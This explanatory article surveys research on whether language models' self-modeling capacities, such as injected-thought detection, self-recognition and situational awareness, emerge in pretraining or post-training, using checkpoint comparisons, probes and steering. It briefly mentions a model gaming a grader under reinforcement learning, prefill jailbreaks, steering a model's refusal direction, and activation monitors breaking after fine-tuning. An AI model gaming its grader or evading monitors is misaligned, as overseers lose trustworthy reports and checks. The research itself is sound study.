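# Which self-modeling capacities language models acquire in post-training rather than pretraining

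## What are self-modeling capacities, and which training stages could produce them?

A self-modeling capacity is a language model's ability to represent or report facts about itself, such as the character it plays, the state of its activations, the limits of its knowledge or the situation it is in. Developers build chat assistants in two phases. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. A self-modeling capacity could arise in either phase, or in a particular step of one, and different capacities may arise at different points.

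*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether the base and assistant versions of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, could detect "thoughts" injected into their neural activity. The researchers told each model that they could inject thoughts and would do so in half of the trials. In those trials, they added a pattern representing a word such as "bread" to the activations partway through the network. In the control trials, they added nothing. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. The base model said yes in about 40% of the injected trials and 42% of the controls, so a yes did not indicate that a thought had been injected. The assistant version said yes in about 39% of the injected trials and 0% of the controls.

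The two models do equally well on the injected trials. They differ only on the controls, where the assistant no longer says yes. Something in post-training caused this change, but comparing one model before and after post-training cannot show which step was responsible, or whether the base model already had the necessary machinery and failed to use it in its answers.

### Four capacities

The research literature covers at least four kinds of self-modeling:

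- The assistant character. A chat model answers as a persona, usually a helpful AI with a name and a maker, and it can describe that persona's traits and habits.
- Reports on internal states. The injected-thought test belongs here. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for a genuine report: it is accurate, it depends causally on the state it describes, the model could not have inferred it from its own earlier output, and it rests on an internal representation of the state rather than on a bare impulse to say a word. Lindsey has only indirect evidence for the last condition.
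- Knowledge of one's own knowledge and text. This covers whether a model can tell in advance that it will get a question right, and whether it can recognize a passage as its own writing.
- Awareness of one's situation. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, call a model situationally aware if it knows how developers build and test models like it, can recognize which stage it is in at the moment, and knows that these facts apply to itself.

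Berglund and colleagues illustrate the last clause with an amnesiac Brad Pitt who reads a newspaper story about Brad Pitt. He learns that the actor needs a daily medicine, but he won't look for it until he suspects that he is the actor. Similarly, a model could know a lot about language models without ever applying that knowledge to itself.

Terms vary between authors. Lindsey, for instance, reserves "introspection" for access to internal states and uses "self-modeling" for a model's predictions of its own behavior. Evidence from inside the networks also gives the division some support. When Lindsey injected concepts into Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, the model reported injected thoughts most often if the injection was about two thirds of the way through the layers. In a related test, which asked whether the model had meant to say a word that the experimenter had inserted into its response,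 the most effective layer was only slightly past the middle. Different forms of self-report therefore probably rely on different mechanisms, and a finding about one is weak evidence about another.

These terms describe what a model represents and what it can report, and none of them implies experience. Lindsey writes that the Claude results could arguably count as evidence for "access consciousness", meaning information available for reasoning and report, but that they are not evidence about subjective experience. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* includes a similar warning about its own results.

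### The residual stream, directions, probes and steering

Much of the evidence comes from inside the models, which are a type of network called a transformer. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues named this vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). It starts as a representation of the token alone. Each layer reads from it, computes something, and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. A layer's output stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. In large models the vector has thousands of dimensions, sometimes tens of thousands, so it can hold many pieces of information at once.

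Attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. MLP layers, the other main component, transform the information at each position separately. After the final layer, the vector at the last position determines the next token. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, whatever the model has worked out about the text must therefore reach the last position before it can affect the answer. The step from information in the activations to an answer is called the readout, and it can fail even when the information is intact. Laubrock found that with negated statements, the activations of every model tested showed whether a statement was true, but several base models did not use this information in their answers. Post-training corrected those answers.

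Many properties correspond to a direction in activation space, a vector along which activations shift when the property is present. To get the direction for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when the user asked to hear about bread and subtracted its average activations for a hundred other words. Similarly, the direction for a trait such as honesty is the average of the activations on honest answers minus the average on dishonest ones.

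A linear probe is a simple classifier that tests whether a model's activations contain information about a property. It computes a weighted sum of the entries in an activation vector and compares the sum with a threshold. Researchers fit the weights on labeled examples. A successful probe shows that the information is present in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it.

Steering tests whether a direction $v$ causally influences a model's output. While the model runs, a researcher replaces the residual stream activation $x$ with $x + \alpha v$ and observes how the output changes. Concept injection, as in the opening case, is steering followed by asking the model whether anything seems unusual. The researchers steered Gemma at layer 37 of 62 with a strength of $\alpha = 4$.

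### What each stage trains

OLMo 3, a model family from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, can serve as the example for the training stages because *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents each one.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the largest, at up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The model predicts each next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. There are reasons to expect some self-modeling from this stage alone. The text includes papers, code and posts about language models, from which a model can learn how developers train and test such systems. Berglund and colleagues thought it plausible that a language model's picture of the world, if detailed enough, would come to include the language model itself. Predicting what people say also means tracking what they know and think, and Lindsey suggests that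 mechanisms for modeling characters' minds could later be used for self-report. Training on this loss also encourages calibrated probabilities, because overconfidence about facts the model has not learned increases the loss.

There are also clear reasons to doubt that pretraining teaches accurate self-report. Other people wrote the training text, and none of it describes the current state of the network processing it, so pretraining doesn't reward accurate self-report. The text is also full of people describing their inner lives, which teaches a model to sound introspective whether or not it is. The base Gemma model's tendency to say yes with or without an injection looks like this kind of imitation, though nobody has traced it to particular training text.

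Mid-training continues the same next-token objective on a smaller, more selective mix, which is 100 billion tokens for OLMo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous generation, describes the purpose of mid-training as adding knowledge and patching weak capabilities. Mid-training counts as part of making the base model, but it makes comparisons between the base model and the assistant harder to interpret. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in OLMo 3's mix to prepare for post-training. If the base model shows an assistant-like capacity, it may have learned it from assistant-style text rather than ordinary documents.

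Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of post-training. The model learns to imitate example answers to a curated set of prompts, with the same type of loss as in pretraining but computed on the answers. Explicit statements about the model's identity are introduced at this stage. The roughly 2.27 million SFT examples for the 7B reasoning version of OLMo 3 include 290 "Olmo Identity Prompts", about one in 7,800, and the developers filtered out examples that mention other model makers. A model can learn from such data to give its name and maker correctly, but the answer is accurate because the developers chose it, and the model can repeat it without examining its own internal states. Much of the remaining data works against self-knowledge because other models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote many of the answers and reasoning traces. Doubt expressed in one of these traces reflects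 what was difficult for the model that wrote it.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) works on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it as a simpler substitute for training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

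Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The model being trained gives an answer probability $\pi_\theta$, and a frozen reference model, normally the SFT checkpoint, gives it probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how much more likely each answer has become since DPO began. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss counts departures from the reference model. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps the difference into the range from 0 to 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the pairs. At the start the two models are identical, so the difference is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with the strongest updates on pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

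SFT only shows the model what to say. DPO also lowers the probability of an answer the model might otherwise have given, and this contrast can teach things that imitation cannot. Ettinger and colleagues found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B made OLMo 3 worse, but the same traces helped when they were paired with poorer answers and used for DPO. Training a model to tell two answers apart might sharpen discrimination more generally, but it is much less obvious why that should extend to the model's own activations, which do not appear in the DPO loss.

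Reinforcement learning (RL) is the last stage. The model generates its own answers, a checker or grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal et al., 2025) gives correct mathematical solutions and passed unit tests as typical sources of reward. OLMo 3 also uses RL on general chat, where no simple check exists. Of all the stages, RL most directly ties how a model is trained to what it does. A model that catches its own mistakes will score better, and so may one that works out what the grader rewards. But a checker that scores only the final result does not reward an accurate account of how the model reached it.

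Apart from a few identity examples, the documented OLMo 3 recipe includes no training aimed at self-modeling, so any such capacity that appears is probably a by-product. Lindsey likewise argues that because the Claude models never encountered concept injection in training, the mechanism that detects it must have developed for some other purpose. A model's ability to recognize its own words, at least, may have developed to resist jailbreaks in which users write part of the assistant's reply.

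Many researchers would expect post-training to contribute little, but Laubrock's results support this only in part. The expectation follows from the superficial alignment hypothesis, an influential view that models learn what they know in pretraining and that post-training mainly teaches format and style. In support of this view, a good prompt or a few examples can draw much assistant-like behavior out of a base model. Post-training can also be much shorter than pretraining. For the 32B version of OLMo 3, it took about 9 days, compared with about 47 for pretraining and mid-training together. In Laubrock's results, what the models represented about a text changed little, but the readout changed enough to make some judgments much better and others worse, and the changes were not confined to the final layers. The effects also differ by stage. Li and colleagues found that SFT and DPO spread a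 model's activations over more dimensions, whereas RL concentrated them in fewer. This is not direct evidence about self-modeling, but it is a good reason to consider the stages of post-training separately.

### Why a few open model families carry most of the evidence

To separate the effects of each stage, researchers need a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights, from the end of each one. Most open-weight developers publish the final model but not the intermediate post-training checkpoints, and some, as with Qwen 3 32B, don't publish the base model either. The Allen Institute publishes checkpoints from the whole sequence. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists base, SFT, DPO and final checkpoints for OLMo 2 at four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, OLMo 3 at 7 billion and OLMo 3.1 at 32 billion, which starts from the OLMo 3 base model. All are free to download without an access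 request. Researchers can also use Apertus, a fully open family from Switzerland, to check findings against a different developer's training recipe. Laubrock tested Apertus 1.5 alongside OLMo 2 and OLMo 3.

Because the data and code are also public, researchers can rerun a stage as well as inspect it. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of how to tell which texts a model has trained on, researchers restarted OLMo 2 1B from the end of its main pretraining run and replaced selected pieces of the mid-training data. They then put the altered model and a control through SFT, DPO and RL with identical settings. The same design would suit studying self-modeling.

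This reliance on a few families is a limitation because the models are small compared with the leading commercial systems, and several share one laboratory's methods and part of its data. Each new training stage also changes both the objective and the data, so a jump in a capacity between the SFT and DPO checkpoints could come from either.

For closed models, only the maker can run the comparison, because outsiders have no access to the unreleased versions. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, could test base versions of Claude and unreleased "helpful-only" variants, which share a base model with the public versions but went through post-training designed to minimize refusals. But Lindsey warns that the Claude models differ from one another in too many ways to determine why one does better than another.

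## How can a capacity that post-training created be told apart from one it only revealed?

When an assistant passes a self-report test that its base model fails, there are at least four possible explanations of what post-training changed. The two scores do not distinguish between them, and each requires different evidence.

- Created. The base model lacks the capacity and post-training builds it. Probes should find no trace of the relevant information in the base model, and neither a good prompt nor a little extra training should bring the behavior out.
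- Strengthened. The base model already represents the property, but weakly. A probe should read it above chance in the base model and more accurately afterwards, ideally along the same direction.
- Connected. The base model represents the property well, but its answers do not use it. Probes should do about equally well before and after, while the answers improve.
- Willingness. The base model's answers already depend on the property, but it says yes too easily or too rarely. Its ability to separate the two kinds of case should stay the same while its rate of yes answers changes.

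A training stage can do more than one of these at once.

### Why creation is hard to prove

A language model gives nearly every string some probability, so almost no answer is impossible for a base model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, therefore consider what a model can practically produce with limited sampling and search. They call training elicitation if it makes those behaviors more frequent, and creation if it makes new behaviors practical to produce. Knowing whether a model was trained with SFT or RL is not enough to tell which occurred. SFT on a stronger model's answers can teach behavior that the base model would never have produced, and RL that stays close to its starting model mostly reweights behaviors that model already had.

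Li and Liu's formula for RL shows how reweighting can look like creation. Suppose training maximizes a reward $R$ but penalizes departures from the base model $p_0$, with a constant $\beta$ that sets the size of the penalty. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, the ideal trained model $q$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(b)} + \frac{R(a)-R(b)}{\beta}$$

If $b$ is a thousand times as likely as $a$ in the base model, a reward advantage of $5\beta$ still leaves $a$ only about 15% as likely as $b$. An advantage of $9\beta$ makes $a$ eight times as likely as $b$. Someone who looked only at typical answers would see a new behavior, although training had only multiplied a probability that the base model already assigned to it.

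Researchers usually look for such rare behavior by sampling many answers. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines expansion as solving at least one problem that the base model cannot solve at any sampling budget, but experiments can only test limited budgets. In *KARL* (2026), which used RL to train agents, the trained model's best result in two attempts beat the starting model's best in sixteen. This is some evidence of a new capability, but if the starting model finds a solution once in a hundred tries on average, sixteen attempts would miss it about 85% of the time.

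Repeated sampling is useless for yes-or-no questions, because a model that guesses will soon be right. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) gives a similar warning about tasks with few possible answers. Sampling is more informative when the model has to name an injected concept, because a lucky guess is unlikely.

Qu also distinguishes complete solutions from their component skills. In experiments on synthetic tasks with three small models, some checkpoints performed every component skill reliably but did not improve under RL, because they never produced a complete solution for RL to reward. After modest supervised practice in combining the skills, RL brought large gains. Self-report could fail in the same way if a model registers a disturbance and understands the question but doesn't use what it registered to answer. Qu adds that failing a test of a component skill doesn't prove the model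 lacks that skill, since the researcher may have divided up the task wrongly or tested the skill in the wrong context.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a framework from psychology, separates willingness from the other three verdicts. It assumes that the judge gets some amount of evidence on each trial, which varies randomly but tends to be higher when a signal is present. The judge says yes when the evidence exceeds a threshold. A yes is a hit if a signal is present and a false alarm otherwise.

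Sensitivity, written $d'$, is the distance between the average evidence on the two kinds of trial, measured in units of their spread. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, which assume normally distributed evidence with equal spread:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

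$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false alarm rate})\right]$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. Sensitivity, $d'$, is zero when the judge cannot separate the two cases. The criterion, $c$, is positive when the judge is reluctant to say yes. *Invisible stimuli, implicit thresholds* (2013) explains that a stricter criterion lowers both hits and false alarms. Sensitivity is separate from the criterion.

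Three invented models show the difference:

| Model | Hits | False alarms | Hits minus false alarms | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 42% | −2 points | −0.05 | 0.23 |
| B | 39% | 1% | 38 points | 2.05 | 1.30 |
| C | 85% | 15% | 70 points | 2.07 | 0.00 |

For model B, $z(0.39)$ is −0.28 and $z(0.01)$ is −2.33, so $d'$ is −0.28 + 2.33 = 2.05. Models B and C are almost equally good at telling the cases apart, but the gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate is nearly twice as large for C as for B. If B and C were successive checkpoints, a researcher who subtracted the false-alarm rate from the hit rate would report a gain of 32 points, even though mostly the threshold had changed.

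Models A and B resemble the base and assistant versions of Gemma in the injected-thought test. Moving A's threshold could not turn it into B, because A has no sensitivity. A change in willingness alone therefore can't explain the Gemma result, though we can't tell from the numbers which of the other three verdicts is right.

The Gemma assistant had no false alarms, so the formula gives an infinite $d'$, because $z(0)$ is minus infinity. A common correction, which Laubrock uses for the criterion, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With 39% hits and no false alarms, the corrected $d'$ is 2.30 for 100 trials of each kind and 3.01 for 1,000, so its exact value means little when false alarms are this rare.

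Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* scores a model by the rate at which it both detects and correctly names an injected concept, minus the rate at which it claims to detect one on control trials. None of the base models tested scored above zero. But a base model that noticed injections without being able to name them would get no credit for noticing, and false alarms could put its score below zero, so the result doesn't rule out some ability to detect injections.

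Training can change a model's willingness to act or say yes (its criterion) with almost no change in its ability to tell when it should (its sensitivity). Dong and colleagues tested whether models recognize when an action, such as using a tool, is warranted. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it too often, yet their accuracy was nearly the same. The researchers then steered models toward acting and trained each of four models to imitate its own steered copy. This training moved the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity, whereas training on correct answers moved the criterion and also raised sensitivity. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in OLMo 3.1, where DPO made the model more reluctant to say yes without lowering its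 sensitivity.

A model may also appear to have a strict criterion only because it is biased toward the word "No". To check this, Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. In four of the 16 models they tested this way, this bias accounted for almost all of the apparent caution.

### Testing base models fairly

All of these measures assume that the model is answering the question, which is often doubtful with a base model. A base model has no chat format and no particular tendency to answer, so it may continue a question with another question. Small changes to the prompt can also have large effects. When Laubrock asked models whether a human or an AI had written a text, the OLMo 2 base model answered "AI" for 89% of short chat messages with the two options in one order and 0% with the order reversed. *Emergent Introspection in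 AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) found that injected-thought tests on open models are also highly sensitive to the prompt, although some evidence of detection survived its controls.

The simplest remedy is to write the test as a plain-text dialogue. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* gave base models lines beginning "User:" and "Assistant:". The base model then continues a transcript, so its answer may reflect what speakers in transcripts tend to say. If the assistant gets its usual chat format while the base model gets plain text, the comparison mixes the effects of training and format. When Laubrock had Gemma 3 12B judge who had written textbook summaries, $d'$ was 1.64 for the base model and 0.68 for the assistant on the same plain prompt, but 0.27 for the assistant in its chat format. Almost a third of the apparent decline from 1.64 to 0.27 came from the format, so Laubrock based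 the main comparisons on identical prompts.

A forced-choice test removes the threshold for saying yes. The researcher disturbs one of two sentences and asks the model which one it was, instead of asking whether a single sentence was disturbed. In theory the share of correct choices is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Phi$ is the inverse of $z$. Models B and C would both score about 93%, and model A about 49%.

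Results can also be biased if a subject who detects nothing always picks the same option, since that answer is right whenever the signal is there. *A mathematical model for distinguishing bias from sensitivity effects* (2013) describes this problem for human and animal experiments. OLMo 3.1 scored below chance on weak disturbances because it answered "neither". The disturbance might also draw the model toward a sentence regardless of the question. Fornasiere and colleagues checked for this with unrelated questions, such as which sentence was about animals, and used only disturbance strengths at which the models still answered at least 95% of them correctly.

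A third option is to use $\log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$ as a graded score. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen signal trial scores higher than a randomly chosen control trial, and $d' = \sqrt{2}\,z(\text{AUC})$. This measure works even if the model always gives the same answer.

It also helps to distinguish information that never reaches a model's output from information that reaches it but doesn't change the answer because the threshold is badly placed. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) construct an example of the second case in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their model chooses between answers 0 and 1. Its score for answer 0 is always 0, and its score for answer 1 is −2 when the truth is 0 and −1 when the truth is 1. The model therefore always answers 0, although a probe inside it can find the truth every time. The output scores also separate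 the two cases perfectly, so only the threshold is wrong, even though the answers alone suggest that the information never reaches the output.

Laubrock's results on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", pass this stricter test. In the Apertus base model, a probe separated true statements from false ones perfectly, but the graded answers had a $d'$ of −0.88, so they tended to rank the statements backwards, which a misplaced threshold cannot cause. After SFT, the answers' $d'$ rose to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure, and the probe remained perfect. This is good evidence that SFT connected existing information to the answer. In OLMo 2, SFT also substantially changed how the model represented the statement itself, so a better connection was not the full explanation there.

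Graded scores become unreliable when a model assigns little probability to either answer word. Laubrock excluded conditions from the main comparisons if the two words together received less than 30% of the probability, and some Gemma base models fell below that. An injection can also make an uncertain model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that injections shifted the probability of yes by up to 39.1 percentage points on introspective questions and by less than 0.2 on factual ones. In several conditions, however, the probability shifted more on deliberately confusing questions than on introspective ones.

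Finally, including examples with correct answers in the prompt shows a base model what kind of answer the researcher wants, but it may also teach the model the task. In Laubrock's authorship test, two examples hardly helped, while sixteen reliably raised sensitivity on the chat messages in 8 of 11 cases. Success after sixteen examples suggests that the information was available, but doesn't show that the model would have reported it unprompted. Models can also copy the label of the last example, so Laubrock alternated that label between sets.

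### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, that post-training mainly teaches format and style, in *LIMA*. To test it, they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMa model on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without preference training or RL. Human raters judged its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons. The model could hold a conversation even though the examples included none, and adding 30 dialogues made it much better at conversation. Thirty dialogues seem far too few to build that ability from nothing.

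Raters can prefer a model's answers even when the model is worse at the task. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the LIMA examples or 1,000 grade-school math problems. On GSM8K, a test of such problems, the LIMA version solved 14.7% and the math version 46.5%, but GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the LIMA version's answers 84.4% of the time. Formatting errors leveled off after about 100 training examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also found that superficial changes were enough for safety and for avoiding toxic text, but not for math or factual questions.

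Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace much of this dispute to vague terms and propose to count bits. Their measure is the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score when it has access to the model's weights:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

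Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the weights and $P$ the program, which may contain a prompt, training examples or small additions to the weights. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, was enough to raise OLMo 3 32B's score on GSM8K to 72.2%. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models exceeded 29.6%.

The pretrained OLMo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its maximum score, while after post-training, programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference. Part of this drop may come from GSM8K training data in the post-training mix. The lengths are also upper bounds, since shorter programs may exist. Even so, both camps could be right by this measure, because a base model needs only a little information to reach a good score but much more to reach its best.

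Pretraining text covers tasks like math but not reports on the model's own activations, so success on math is weak evidence about whether the capacity for self-report existed before post-training. A more direct test would be to count the bits a base model needs before it can report an injected thought.

### Observing stages and testing causes

Comparisons of released checkpoints are observational, since several things change at once from one stage to the next. The order of stages may matter too. Qu cites experiments in which SFT followed by RL mostly made a model more likely to give answers it already favored, while RL applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint also helped it solve more problems when given many attempts. A capacity that appears at the DPO checkpoint might therefore depend on the SFT before it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested this for injected thoughts by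 applying DPO directly to a base model, which still learned to tell injections from controls.

A controlled study trains several copies of one checkpoint, varying only one factor between them. Laubrock turned to this design after finding that SFT had improved judgments of negated statements in OLMo 2 and Apertus but mostly worsened judgments of authorship. A search of the SFT data found thousands of true-or-false tasks and no authorship tasks. This could explain the results, but the data differ in many other ways.

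Laubrock then fine-tuned copies of the OLMo 2 7B base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Some copies also received about 2,000 authorship judgments of German news texts, with labels that were correct, random, or based on the stereotype that AI writing is formal. Others received an unrelated judgment task or no extra data. Laubrock trained each version three times with different random seeds. On newspaper texts from a separate source, $d'$ was 2.18 after training with correct labels and −0.06 after training with random labels.

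The random labels serve as a control because they teach the model to use the answer words without teaching it which answer is right. Copies trained on conversations alone gave those words only about 65% to 76% of the probability, compared with nearly 100% for copies trained on authorship judgments. Probes detected authorship about as well before training as after, so the correct labels made the model's answers use information that the base model already represented. The benefit did not extend to chat messages, where the correct labels lowered $d'$ to −0.58 because the features that distinguish AI-written news are misleading in chat.

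The experiment did not reproduce the decline seen in the official OLMo 2 model. On the newspaper texts, the official SFT checkpoint had a $d'$ of −0.54, while the copies trained on conversations alone stayed at −0.06. Those copies saw only about 2% of the official conversations and trained small adapters instead of all the weights. The labels can change how a model uses what it represents, but the cause of the official model's decline is still unknown. Finding it would probably require rerunning the full SFT stage with suspected parts of the data removed.

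## How are the internal representations of two checkpoints compared?

Distinguishing a new representation from a new readout of an existing one requires comparing the checkpoints' activations as well as their answers. A similarity score summarizes how alike two whole sets of activations are. Cosines and probes track one property across checkpoints. Stitching and patching can test causes, because they move parts of one checkpoint into another to see whether the answers change.

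Two checkpoints of one model are much easier to compare than two unrelated models because post-training starts from the base model's weights. Each coordinate of the residual stream therefore begins with the same role in both checkpoints, and a direction or layer taken from one often still works in the other.

### Overall similarity

The usual score is linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced for neural networks. A researcher runs the same inputs through both checkpoints and records the activations at the same layer and position. The activations from one checkpoint form the rows of a matrix $X$ and those from the other the rows of $Y$. After subtracting the mean of each column,

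$$\text{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\;\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine of the angle between two tables, each of which lists how similar every pair of inputs is within one network. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotating or mirroring the activation space, or multiplying every activation by the same constant, leaves it unchanged.

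Because the formula squares the entries, directions with large variation dominate it. Here is an invented example with two coordinates, where the first number encodes the topic of a statement and the second encodes whether it is true:

| Statement | Base | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography, true | (10, 1) | (10, 0) | (10, −1) |
| Geography, false | (10, −1) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) |
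| Biology, true | (−10, 1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, −1) |
| Biology, false | (−10, −1) | (−10, 0) | (−10, 1) |

For the base model and checkpoint B, the numerator is 400² = 160,000 and the denominator is √160,016 × 400, so CKA is 0.99995, although B has lost all information about truth. For the base model and checkpoint C, CKA is exactly 1, because C is a mirror image of the base model. But a later layer that reads the second number as the base model's layers do would classify every true statement as false.

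Real models also store important information outside their high-variance directions. When Li and colleagues removed the 50 directions of greatest variance from OLMo 2 7B's final activations, its accuracy on a set of science questions stayed at 97.0%. Keeping only those 50 directions reduced it to 30.8%. A change to one self-modeling capacity could easily be too small to affect CKA.

CKA scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that irrelevant noise can lower the CKA between otherwise identical representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of networks that compute the same function but whose CKA approaches zero.

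Sample size is another problem. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) warns that the standard score approaches 1 even for unrelated random data when there are far more dimensions than inputs, and describes a debiased version. Laubrock computed the standard score on 238 texts in about 4,000 dimensions. Two matrices of that size filled with independent random numbers would score about 4,000/4,238, or 0.94. Real activations are less evenly spread, so the bias is probably smaller. Still, the scores of 0.97 to 0.999 that Laubrock found at the positions of the text in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus are weak evidence that nothing changed there. The contrast with scores as low as 0.44 at the position where the answer forms is more informative.

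### Following one property across checkpoints

A more specific test is to compute the direction for a property separately in each checkpoint and take the cosine between the two. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a moderate value indicates a relationship. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for the base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The SFT and instruct versions come from different developers who each started from the base model, so they are not successive stages of training. The direction separating true from false statements was very similar in all three versions. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests, which controls refusals, had a very low cosine between the base model and either of the others. A later section applies the same comparison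 to evaluation awareness.

Probe transfer tests whether a probe fitted on one checkpoint works on another. Du and colleagues trained truth probes on the base model and tested them on the instruct model's activations. These probes scored 95.9% on statements about cities, compared with 94.7% for probes trained on the instruct model itself. Across six sets of statements, the two kinds of probe never differed by more than 3.8 points, and the base model's probes did better on three sets. In steering, adding the base model's truth direction flipped the later models' true-or-false answers about as well as adding their own directions did.

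The results for refusal were different. Adding its own refusal direction made the instruct model refuse 100% of harmless requests. Adding the SFT model's direction made it refuse 98%, but adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8%. This suggests that post-training built much of the refusal mechanism anew. However, the base model's direction made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless requests. That direction may also have been a poor estimate, since removing it from the base model only lowered refusals of harmful requests from 21% to 17%.

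If a probe trained on the earlier checkpoint fails on the later one, refitting it on the later checkpoint can show why. If the refitted probe succeeds, the information is still present, but along a different direction. If the refitted probe also fails, the information is no longer linearly readable at that layer and position.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that fine-tuning mostly moved representations rather than erasing them. Duan trained probes for properties such as harmfulness and private information on two assistant models, then fine-tuned the models with small adapters. In 43% of the test cases, the old probe's AUC fell by at least 0.05. Refitting the probes in a sample of cases recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. A map between the old and new activations, fitted without labels, also repaired all 111 probes that needed it. Both models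 were already assistants, so the result may understate how much representations change when a base model first becomes one.

RL can move and weaken a signal at once. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo 3 model through RL on coding tasks. The accuracy of a probe fitted before RL fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while that of probes refitted during RL fell only to 79.2%. They caution that these numbers don't cleanly separate how much the signal moved from how much it weakened.

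Ravulapalli and Chadha also compared the four released stages of OLMo 2 7B on a memory test. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words, and asked which task went with one of the names. The model failed on 194 of 400 trials before post-training, 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after RL. A probe's accuracy at identifying the correct task rose from 0.787 to 0.953 at SFT and then leveled off.

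Ravulapalli and Chadha warn that the comparison does not establish which training stage formed the representation. The base model's 0.787 is already far above chance, so SFT more likely strengthened the representation than created it. But the probe read the last position of the prompt, and the pairing appeared much earlier, so SFT may have improved retrieval of the stored pairing without changing the pairing itself. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the SFT objective from that of the SFT data, and the raw results behind it are not in the public release.

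### Swapping parts of two checkpoints

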